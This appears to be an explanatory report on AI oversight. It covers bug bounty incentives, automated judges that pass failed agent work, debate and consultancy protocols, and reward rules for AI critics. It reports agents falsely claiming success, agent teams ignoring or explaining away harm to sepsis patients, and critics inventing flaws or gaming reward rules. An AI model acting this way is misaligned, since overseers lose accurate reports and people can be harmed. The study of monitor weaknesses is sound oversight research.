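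GitHub (2026) now pays members of the public between $250 for a minor flaw and $10,000 for a critical one. An invitation-only group earns between $1,000 and $30,000 or more for the same findings. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), the public rates fell by at least half at every level. Testers can qualify for the invitation-only group with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. Testers without a good enough record of valid reports can submit only a limited number, up to four at first.

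Two months earlier, GitHub had started requiring a working demonstration of each flaw. It also replaced cash with branded merchandise for reports that led to a fix but involved no significant risk. It still allows AI tools, but testers must check what the tools produce. Reporting something on its published list of exclusions can lower a tester's reputation score.

Each of these filters makes true reports more expensive as well as false ones. Suppose a programme pays $4,000 for a flaw, and writing up a suspicion takes $200 worth of a tester's time. Reporting is worthwhile for anyone more than 5% sure of being right. If the programme halves the payment and requires a demonstration that raises the tester's cost to $800, the tester has to be more than 40% sure. That discourages wild guesses, but it also discourages testers who are 30% sure and would have been right about three times in ten.

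A filter that deters some genuine reports can still increase the number a company finds. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are genuine, and has time to read 300. If it picks 300 at random, it will find about 15 of the genuine ones. If a filter deters 90% of the false reports and 20% of the genuine ones, 135 reports remain, and the company can read them all and find 40 genuine ones. But if the company had time to read all 1,000, it would find ten more genuine reports without the filter than with it.

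The filter also makes an empty list weaker evidence that a system has no serious flaw. If the filter lowers the chance that such a flaw comes to light from 0.8 to 0.64, the risk that one exists despite an empty list rises from 8% to 13% in the earlier example. When a company tightens its rules and then receives fewer reports, the rules therefore probably explain some of the decline.

Google's experience offers some support for GitHub's approach. Most newcomers to Google's programme never found a flaw that counted, so a cap on early submissions should remove far more worthless reports than useful ones. Paying proven testers more also makes sense if higher pay increases the supply of the best reports most. But Google's raise also attracted a few excellent newcomers, and GitHub pays newcomers the lower public rate for a first critical finding. GitHub has not published figures that would show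 whether such people now go elsewhere. Simply comparing the number of reports before and after the change would mislead, because reports filed before 27 July still earned the old rates, which gave testers a reason to hurry.

Requiring a demonstration is probably a bigger obstacle to reporting harmful model behaviour than to reporting ordinary software flaws. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a tester may see a real fault but be unable to reproduce it. OpenAI's 50% rule for hijacked agents excludes an attack that works one time in ten, even though such an attack could harm many people if the product has millions of users.

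### Betting for and against a model

None of the programmes described here lets people bet on both sides of a model's safety. Gray Swan pays successful attackers, but someone who correctly predicts that every attack will fail earns nothing.

In a two-sided market, traders could buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an independent panel confirms a serious flaw in a model by the end of the year. People who had searched hard and found nothing could profit by selling the contract, so their work would affect the price. A tester who had found a flaw could buy the contract before reporting the flaw, and would profit even if the developer's bounty excluded flaws of that kind.

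A tester who held contracts in such a market would have a reason to exaggerate a minor fault, and the developer could sell contracts to make its model look safer. The price would also reflect the chance that somebody finds and proves a flaw, which is lower than the chance that one exists. If there is a 30% chance of a flaw, the contract should cost 24 cents if testers would have an 80% chance of exposing it, but 6 cents if they would have a 20% chance. A price of 6 cents could therefore mean that the model is probably sound or that hardly anyone is testing it.

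## Automated judges that pass failed work

AI models produce far more work than people can check, so developers often use a second model to judge it. The second model is not paid, and criticising the work brings it no reprisal or lost friendship. If verdicts were too favourable only because criticism harms the critic, automated judges should reject good work about as often as they pass bad work. In a broad recent test, 23 of 27 judges were more likely to pass failed work than to reject successful work, so their leniency needs another explanation.

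### Twenty-seven judges and 1,019 runs

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of computer-using agents, which are models that carry out tasks by clicking, typing and running commands. Agents from four model families attempted tasks on websites, Android phones, and Windows and Ubuntu computers. Three people independently labelled each run a success or a failure, and senior reviewers settled the quarter of cases where they disagreed. The reviewers also discarded some runs with other problems, leaving 440 successes and 579 failures.

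Each judge read the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the last five screenshots, then gave a verdict. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. Sun and colleagues pooled the judges' mistakes and counted about three false acceptances for each false rejection. Among the strongest judges, there were about two for each false rejection.

Because failures outnumbered successes, even a judge with equal error rates on both would make about 1.3 false acceptances for each false rejection. Error rates therefore give a fairer comparison than counts. The last two columns cover 284 especially difficult runs, most of which the human annotators had disagreed on.

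| Judge | Failures passed | Successes rejected | Difficult failures passed | Difficult successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 9% | 30% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18% | 4% | 50% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 54% | under 1% | 98% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 27% | 23% | 70% |
| Average of all 27 | 23% | 7% | 59% | 22% |

The best judge was nearly even-handed, so much of the two-to-one ratio among the strongest judges comes from the larger number of failures. The average judge was clearly lenient and passed more than half of the difficult failures.

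Sun and colleagues also state that every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task, which made up at least 48% of its errors. That can't be true of GPT-5.2, because its rates imply about 45 false acceptances of any kind and 119 false rejections.

### Believing the agent's account

Sun and colleagues think judges are lenient because they rely more on what the agent wrote than on the screenshots. In one case, several judges passed a run even though the agent never entered a command that the task required and the terminal window showed no trace of it. The judges' instructions included a warning that an agent might wrongly claim success in its record.

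To test this explanation, the researchers changed what the judges could see. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions reduced accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average and reversed 22.7% of verdicts. Showing different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point and reversed 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than were reversed when the same judge was asked again with some randomness in its answers.

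Judges evidently use the text, but it made them more accurate overall, so these figures don't show that the text causes leniency. A better test would remove only the agent's claims of success and count how many failures the judges still pass.

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a test. Its judges received screenshots and basic descriptions of each action, but nothing the agent had written about its work. They recognised 80% to 96% of successes but only 34% to 78% of failures, depending on the model. Judges are therefore lenient even without an agent's account, though having one may make them more so.

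### A search cost that the developer pays

Believing an account takes less work than checking it, so this leniency resembles the effect of search effort on human raters. If the leniency came only from too little computation, adding more should help. In Sun and colleagues' test, longer reasoning raised accuracy by 2.8 points for the weakest judge they tried it on and by 0.4 for the strongest. Giving judges up to sixteen screenshots produced no consistent gain, and a majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by about one point.

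Changing how the judge works helps more. Andrade and colleagues asked each judge to write down what success would look like before it saw the run, and GPT-4.1 Mini then caught 65% of failures instead of 40%. For example, judges often passed an agent that was told to buy the cheapest product of a given type but bought the first search result. A judge that first wrote down what the task required was more likely to detect that the agent never compared prices. The models had the knowledge to do the task but did not use it when they went straight to a verdict.

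Better procedures and access can make a larger difference. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) presents a redesigned judge that passed almost no failed runs, while two older designs passed at least 45% and 22% of them. Giving the older designs the same underlying model improved them only modestly. The judge in *VeriCUA* (2026) can inspect the computer after the agent has finished. In one run, the agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. Two other judges passed the run, but the *VeriCUA* judge found the extra clips in the stored files.

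Unlike a pollution auditor in Gujarat, a model saves no money by skipping checks, but its developer does. Judging all 1,019 runs once cost about $45 with GPT-5.5, which passed 12% of the failed runs, and $2 with Gemini 3 Flash, which passed 20%. A modest training run might need 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $2,300 with GPT-5.5. The cost of checking can still bias the training signal, because a developer who chooses the cheaper judge to save money will reward more failed work.

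Some judges miss flaws even when they have the evidence. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), researchers planted one visible defect in each of 24 reports on computer networks, such as an outdated snapshot or an observation that a later one contradicted. Two judges passed all 24, along with six sound reports. Both were small models, but neither poor perception nor lack of access to the evidence can explain this result. The paper recommends using fixed rules to catch known kinds of defect.

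### Example verdicts in the prompt

Developers often show a judge a few examples of work with the correct verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether the mix of verdicts in these examples affects the judge's decisions. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared answers to questions about videos with reference answers and accepted or rejected each one. The researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only the four examples in the prompt.

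| Accepted examples | Judge's acceptance rate, first dataset (people: 56.5%) | Judge's acceptance rate, second dataset (people: 63.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4 (two sets) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |

The judge's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people's when the examples in its prompt included three acceptances. The rate hardly changed when the examples included three rejections. On the first dataset, the prompt with three acceptances led to 66 false acceptances and seven false rejections.

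Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge was already biased towards acceptance and the rejections only cancelled this bias. Their results give little support for this, because with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers as people did, and it wrongly accepted answers about as often as it wrongly rejected them. They did not record how close the judge was to changing its verdict, which would have tested the idea directly. The result also rests on one small model and one acceptance-heavy set of examples, whose mix of question types differed from that of the other sets.

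Even so, the experiment shows a kind of leniency that has nothing to do with whether criticism is costly. It may be common, because developers tend to choose good work as examples. When people withhold criticism, they could also make automated judges lenient in this way. A developer who took examples from the freelance site's inflated ratings would give the judge mostly approvals. Balancing the examples takes almost no effort, although in this study the judge still often disagreed with people about individual answers.

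### Telling a judge what is at stake

Employers on the freelance site seemed reluctant to harm a freelancer's prospects. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether the stated consequences of a verdict similarly affect AI judges. Three models judged the safety of 1,520 responses, which included sound answers, subtly harmful ones, openly harmful ones and refusals. Each judge saw every response under four prompts, giving 18,240 judgments. One prompt was neutral, and the other three each gave a different consequence: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

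Gupta and colleagues report that the three warnings reduced "unsafe" verdicts by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the warning. In the most extreme case, one judge flagged 23.3% of subtly harmful responses, down from 33.1%, when the prompt mentioned release to millions. They had expected that prompt to make judges stricter. But a judge reluctant to disappoint the other model would be lenient under that prompt too, since a low score would deny that model a reward.

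The evidence for such reluctance is weak. The reductions are smaller, at 0.3 to 2.6 points, in the detailed results for the two safety datasets behind those averages. Judges became more lenient in 46 of the 72 comparisons, became stricter in 16 and did not change in ten. On one of the two datasets, the promise of release made two of the three judges stricter on average. The threat of shutdown had no more effect than the threat of retraining, although shutdown is the worse outcome for the model.

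The neutral prompt was also much shorter than the others, and the study did not test a prompt with an equally long but irrelevant notice, so any text marked "important context" might have shifted the verdicts. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in one judge's written reasoning. Reading a judge's reasoning may therefore not reveal the influence, but the lack of any mention is not evidence about what caused the shift.

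Some of the extra "safe" verdicts were correct. In one dataset, one judge wrongly flagged 10% of the sound responses under the neutral prompt and 7.3% under each of the other prompts.

### Leaving problems to the rest of the team

Agents working in a group can also let flaws pass, even without a separate judge. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. Both the single agent and the team were told to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both.

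The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for two other recent models and no more than about 5 for two less capable ones. Teams were less likely to test the complete program and to notice that it would miss patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix the problem. Some agents ignored the harm, explained it away or left it to a colleague. This resembles *diffusion of responsibility*, in which members of a group do less about a problem because someone else could deal with it.

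In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure depends on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts, and that model had information about how well each program had performed. The link was weaker in a second task, a news recommender, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, often helped. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification. Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

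This case fits the idea of unrewarded criticism better than the others do. An agent lost nothing by reporting a problem, but its assignment did not include dealing with it, and training teaches models to follow assignments closely. The change that helped was assigning responsibility for the whole program.

### Judges that reject good work

GPT-5.2 rejected 27% of the successful runs in Sun and colleagues' test, and 70% of the difficult ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini also leaned towards rejection, as did GPT-5, though only slightly. Strict judges penalised agents for taking an unexpected route, mistook detours for failure, or rejected a run because the final screen did not confirm that it had succeeded. A lenient judge may pass a run on the same incomplete evidence.

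A strict judge can make a system look worse than it is. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people accepted 72% of the legal answers they reviewed, while an AI judge accepted 62%. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct and accepted 3% of those they considered wrong. Some of the rejected answers were accurate but less specific than the judge required. The questions had official answers, which make omissions easy to spot, but a judge of an agent's run often has nothing comparable to check against.

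The direction of error also varies between models on the same task. *UDHRBench* (2026) tests whether judges can recognise human-rights violations in AI responses. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm when its prompt contained no examples, and about five when it did.

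Judges can also be strict because work is unfamiliar. *SLMJury* (2026) finds that 60% to 65% of the errors made by its three best small judges were false acceptances, but many of the false rejections involved correct mathematical solutions with unusual notation or methods. Using such a judge in training would discourage sound but unconventional work.

### Correcting a judge's score

A developer who knows both of a judge's error rates can correct its overall score, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains:

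true success rate = (reported success rate − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

Suppose a judge has the average error rates from Sun and colleagues' test. It passes 23% of failed runs and rejects 7% of successful ones. If an agent succeeds in 43% of its runs, the judge will pass about 53% of all the runs. The formula then gives (0.53 − 0.23) / 0.70, or 43%.

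Like other discounting, this correction fails when the judge's error rates change. On the difficult runs, 30% of which succeeded, judges with the average error rates for that set would report a success rate of about 65%. A developer who still used the old error rates would correct this to 60%, twice the true figure. To avoid this, the developer would need to keep measuring the judge's error rates on recent work that people have checked.

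### Why the default is usually to approve

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish errors, which come from a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability, from biases, in which something irrelevant to quality changes the verdict. The effects of example verdicts and stated consequences are biases, because the work itself stayed the same. Misreading a screenshot is an error, and such errors clearly matter in Sun and colleagues' test, since the failures that judges found hardest to catch depended on reading the screen.

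But weak perception alone doesn't explain why most mistakes are acceptances, because a judge that cannot tell whether a task is finished could just as well reject it, as GPT-5.2 often did. Leniency also requires a tendency to approve unclear cases, which seems to come largely from training. Sun and colleagues trained a small model on nearly 100,000 verdicts on which strong judges agreed, including many failures, and then on a smaller set of mostly failures that looked like successes. The share of failures it passed fell from 40% to 14%, while the share of successes it rejected rose from 1% to 13%. A model about four times as large, trained in the same way, did about equally well.

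The penalties people face for criticism may still be an indirect cause. Many models learn from human ratings, so they could learn raters' reluctance to find fault as well as their judgment of quality. Andrade and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may contribute to judges' leniency, as it may to sycophancy towards users, but they did not test this. A direct test would train two copies of a judge on ratings of the same work, one from raters who risked losing pay for unpopular criticism and one from raters who did not. If the first copy passed more failed work, the risk to raters' pay would have made the judge more lenient.

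## Adding a critic to a one-sided protocol

A judge that reads an agent's account of its own work hears only one side. Researchers study this situation as *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. In *debate*, a second model can contest the answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

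Moving from consultancy to debate is like allowing short sellers into a share market. But in Miller's account, optimists set the price by outbidding everyone else, whereas a judge weighs arguments and can reject an answer that nobody has criticised. Short sellers also lose money when they are wrong, while a critic that raises a false objection loses nothing unless the protocol penalises it.

### Five pairs of models

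In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model answered a problem and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, the answerer also defended its answer. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which read the answer, said whether it agreed, and exchanged two rounds of speeches with the answerer.

The judge could see the whole problem and the answer. In some earlier experiments, such as those in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges could not read the text under discussion, so debate could help simply by showing them evidence they lacked.

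The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, whose solutions can be checked with hidden tests, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from example grids and must apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

Elasky and colleagues measured the judges by *macro-F1*, the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of answers deserving the verdict that receive it. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that passes everything is right 80% of the time, but its F1 is 0.89 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.44. A judge that rejects ten of the twenty wrong answers and none of the correct ones has a macro-F1 of 0.80.

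The error rates below are shares of all the answers judged.

| Author and critic / judge | Task | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy | False acceptances, consultancy → debate | False rejections, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% |
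| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and false rejections stayed roughly flat, but judges still accepted many wrong answers. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's answers were wrong, which implies that its judge accepted roughly 61% of the wrong ones after consultancy and 33% after debate. The Opus judge accepted about 70% of wrong answers after consultancy and 47% after debate.

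On the puzzles, the critic partly undid the effect of the author's defence. When the Opus judge saw only the answer, it wrongly passed 16.0% of all answers and wrongly rejected 21.0%. Adding the defence cut false rejections to 2.5% but raised false acceptances to 27.7%. Debate lowered false acceptances to 18.5%, still slightly above the answer-only rate. Compared with showing the judge only the answer, debate therefore helped mainly by reducing the number of correct answers it rejected. A critic that is free to agree can help in this way because its approval also carries information.

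The experiment varied whether a critic was present, not what the critic gained by finding a fault. Adding a critic is closer to lifting a ban on short selling than to cutting the fee for borrowing shares, so the experiment can't show whether a better-rewarded critic would have caught more faults.

### What made a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is from the answer alone. The judge must also check the criticism instead of repeating it.

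Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate had no effect. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge. Both judges also did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. Claude Opus reviewed samples of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. The share with such signs fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for the gpt-oss judge, and from 67% to 53% for the smaller Qwen judge. In the other three pairings, it was at least 88% in both protocols.

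In one programming problem, the critic correctly warned the gpt-oss judge that a program would fail when its input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program handled zero as a special case, and approved it with 99% confidence. In another, the critic told the larger Qwen judge that a program accepted some impossible inputs. That judge worked out the correct limit itself, devised a new test and rejected the program.

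Since both conditions held or failed together in every pairing, the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. There were also only five pairings, and no person checked the labels for judges' behaviour. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by the same researchers, describes the requirement as a capability threshold for the judge. That threshold can't simply be how accurate the judge is when judging alone, because the gpt-oss judge scored higher on bare answers than the larger Qwen judge (0.79 against 0.66) and still gained nothing from its critic.

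In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. A developer could therefore have obtained nearly the same labels from the critic alone. The reason to keep a judge is that a strong critic might be untrustworthy, but no critic in this experiment was told to mislead.

A critic also helps less when the judge is better. When the researchers replaced the Qwen judge with a model as large as the author, the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. A simpler prompt for the original judge reduced the gain to 7.3, which they consider the more reliable figure. In both cases, consultancy improved and debate hardly changed.

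Two more studies find that the benefit depends on the judge. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had models work through their disagreement together instead of arguing to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse.

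### One critique did most of the work

Judges did about as well after seeing only the answer and the critic's opening statement as they did after a full debate. In the three successful pairings, their verdicts in the two conditions matched 94% to 99% of the time. The short version was also cheaper, at an estimated $0.76 per puzzle for the Claude pairing, compared with $1.55.

Adding a second advocate did not substitute for adding a critic. Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant that wrote and defended its own answer. This did not significantly change the larger Qwen judge's performance, and it lowered the smaller one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

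Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had already found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that rebuttals matter little. Their judge answered questions about stories it could not read. It was right 68% of the time after hearing one consultant, 75% after reading separate cases for both answers, and 77% after a debate. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing both sides. The other two percentage points could have come from the debaters' replies to each other or from their training against an opponent.

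Earlier work by two of the same researchers was much less favourable to debate. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and that judges tended to endorse plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong. The May paper attributes part of this to faulty tests. One programming task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January that means ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote sensible programs, and the judge's approval of them was counted as a mistake. An AI-led review flagged problems in 57% of that benchmark's tasks. This could explain the poor results on that benchmark, but not necessarily those on the reasoning tasks.

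### People judging claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested human judges who already had opinions. The 68 participants, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, judged whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others, a single copy argued for an assigned side, which was correct about half the time. Judges could question the models over three rounds.

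Judges were right in 63.2% of sessions before debate and 70.1% after it. With consultancy, their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The correlation between their final verdicts and the truth was 0.41 after debate and 0.20 after consultancy, where 1 means every verdict was right and 0 means the verdicts were unrelated to the truth. Most of debate's advantage came from judges with mainstream views. Among sceptics, the 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant.

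Single consultants were persuasive even when they were wrong. In the paper, judges ended with the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. About half of the judges who began with the right answer abandoned it after a consultant argued against it.

### Letting the model choose its side

One objection is that these consultants were unrealistically bad. A consultant that must defend a randomly chosen answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always trusts it does no better than a coin toss. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

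In the COVID-19 results, whether consultancy is more accurate than debate depends on how often the consultant is wrong. If judges had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, consultancy would have matched debate's 70% accuracy once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, accuracy would have been about 79%. Consultancy would then have been more accurate overall but worse at catching errors, because judges would still have accepted 63% of the consultant's wrong answers, while in debate they chose the wrong side 30% of the time.

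Forcing a model to defend an answer it rejects may also make its arguments less convincing. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project that its organisers dropped mainly because models such as Claude 3 Opus argued too poorly for wrong answers to easy questions. Weak arguments for wrong answers would make consultancy look better than it should, because they are easier to reject.

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed a fairer baseline in which the model chooses which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by selecting the sessions in which the consultant was assigned the answer it would have given anyway. The consultant was right in 71% to 88% of cases, depending on the type of task. The judges, also AI models, found consultants about equally convincing whether they were right or wrong.

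The researchers tested debate in the same way, with one debater defending the answer it chose and the other opposing it. Judges recognised wrong answers much more often than in open consultancy but accepted somewhat fewer right ones. Overall accuracy was no better, and on some tasks it was worse. The trade-off may still be worthwhile in training, because rewarding a model for wrong answers teaches it to repeat them.

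The opponent in that experiment had to attack every answer, including correct ones, which may be why judges rejected more good work. Elasky and colleagues let the author defend its own answer and let the critic agree with it. Debate still beat consultancy in three pairings, without more false rejections, so forced advocacy does not explain those gains. However, Roger also proposes training the consultant to be as convincing as possible, a tougher test that none of these open-format experiments ran.

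### Confirmation bias

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested open consultancy with human judges. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on three-quarters of the questions. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so few participants could rely on their own knowledge.

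In the first study, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither group beat the model's own accuracy of 75%. But people who had read both sides did better than the other group on the questions the model got wrong, and unlike Kenton's judges, they did not do noticeably worse on the rest. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

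The second study gave people much more opportunity to find mistakes. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Their confidence in the answer rose even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may come to trust the conclusion.

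Some participants could earn $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers rose too. Half of all participants also received a model-written list of questions to research, but it did not improve their accuracy. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer were right 73% of the time, about as often as those who had seen one. The group is small, but the result suggests the model's answer added little to what people could find themselves.

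Making search easier may not help much if people use the extra searching to confirm what they have already accepted. A critic could help by pointing them to a specific fault, but it would not remove every bias. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined people's verdicts on debates about mystery stories. In one story, judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. But across the stories, no type of reasoning protected judges from the biases the study tested.

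## Ways of rewarding an AI critic

An AI critic learns to do whatever its developer rewards in training. If the developer rewards only objections, the critic will object to sound work. If the developer rewards correct verdicts and most of the work is sound, the critic may approve everything. The critic's behaviour depends on how the developer rewards true criticisms, false criticisms, and honest reports that nothing is wrong.

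### Critics trained to find flaws

Early AI critics learned by imitating people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on critiques that people had written of short summaries. They then asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary. Those who could also choose from eight of the model's critiques listed about 50% more faults, though many of the extra ones were minor.

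The researchers checked whether the extra faults were real by having people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. Readers found that flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed (71% with help, 73% without). Readers with help made more criticisms, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

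The researchers made this critic criticise every summary, even perfect ones, and showed readers a separate score for how helpful each critique was likely to be. They also found signs that models could recognise some summaries as flawed without describing the flaw. This resembles a rater who notices a flaw and doesn't report it, although the models may have been unable to put the flaw into words.

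In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT with reinforcement learning. They paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, describe each bug, and rank several critiques of the code. They then trained a reward model on the rankings. Critics trained only on code without planted bugs did much worse.

CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. When ChatGPT itself had made the bugs, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of the contractors 63% of the time. But CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

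The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second person who read the critique confirmed a serious one 24% of the time. Without a critique, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is somewhat biased in the critic's favour, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

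OpenAI could adjust how many problems CriticGPT reported. For each answer, OpenAI used it to generate 28 critiques, then chose the one with the highest total of its reward model score and a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus produced critiques that reported more real bugs but also more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT.

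### What simple rules pay

Here are four simple rules and the points a critic earns under each.

| The developer rewards | True criticism | False criticism | Correct approval | Missed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any objection | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed flaws | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed flaws, with a fine | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a critic reviews 100 answers, 20 of them flawed. A careful critic objects to 15 of the flawed answers and, by mistake, to 10 of the sound ones. If any objection to a flawed answer counts as a true criticism, the careful critic earns the totals in the last column.

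| The developer rewards | Critic that objects to everything | Critic that approves everything | Careful critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any objection | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Confirmed flaws | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Confirmed flaws, with a fine | −60 | 0 | 5 |
| Correct verdicts | 20 | 80 | 85 |

Bug bounties follow the second rule, which helps explain why some programmes receive so many weak reports. The careful critic scores highest under the last two rules. Awarding a point for a correct approval creates the same incentive as deducting one for a false criticism.

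But it beats the critic that approves everything by only 5 points. A weaker critic that caught 8 flaws and made the same 10 mistakes would earn 78 points for correct verdicts, two fewer than if it approved everything. A developer can prevent this by counting each flawed answer four times, which gives flawed and sound answers equal total weight. Approving everything and objecting to everything then both earn 80 points, while the weaker critic earns 102.

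### Critics that object too little or too much

A developer can also base a critic's reward on the revision that follows its critique. In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), one model answered a maths problem, a critic commented on the answer, and the first model revised it. When the critic earned a point for each correct revised answer, it became too cautious. It caused fewer right answers to become wrong but did little to correct wrong ones.

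Another rule gave the critic 1 point when a wrong answer became right and 0.2 points when a right answer stayed right. The critic then corrected more wrong answers but did not get much better at leaving right ones alone. This may be because a critic that fixes one wrong answer and spoils four right ones gains 1 point and forgoes only 0.8, so its score rises even though three fewer answers are right.

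Under every rule of this kind that the researchers tried, the critic got better at judging right answers and worse at judging wrong ones, or the reverse. They therefore first trained it to judge the original answers correctly, and only then added a reward for correct revisions. With the smaller of their two main models, this critic's verdicts on a standard set of maths problems were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the best competing method. The improvement in revised answers was smaller, with 48.6% right, compared with 46.1% for that method and 36.9% with no critic.

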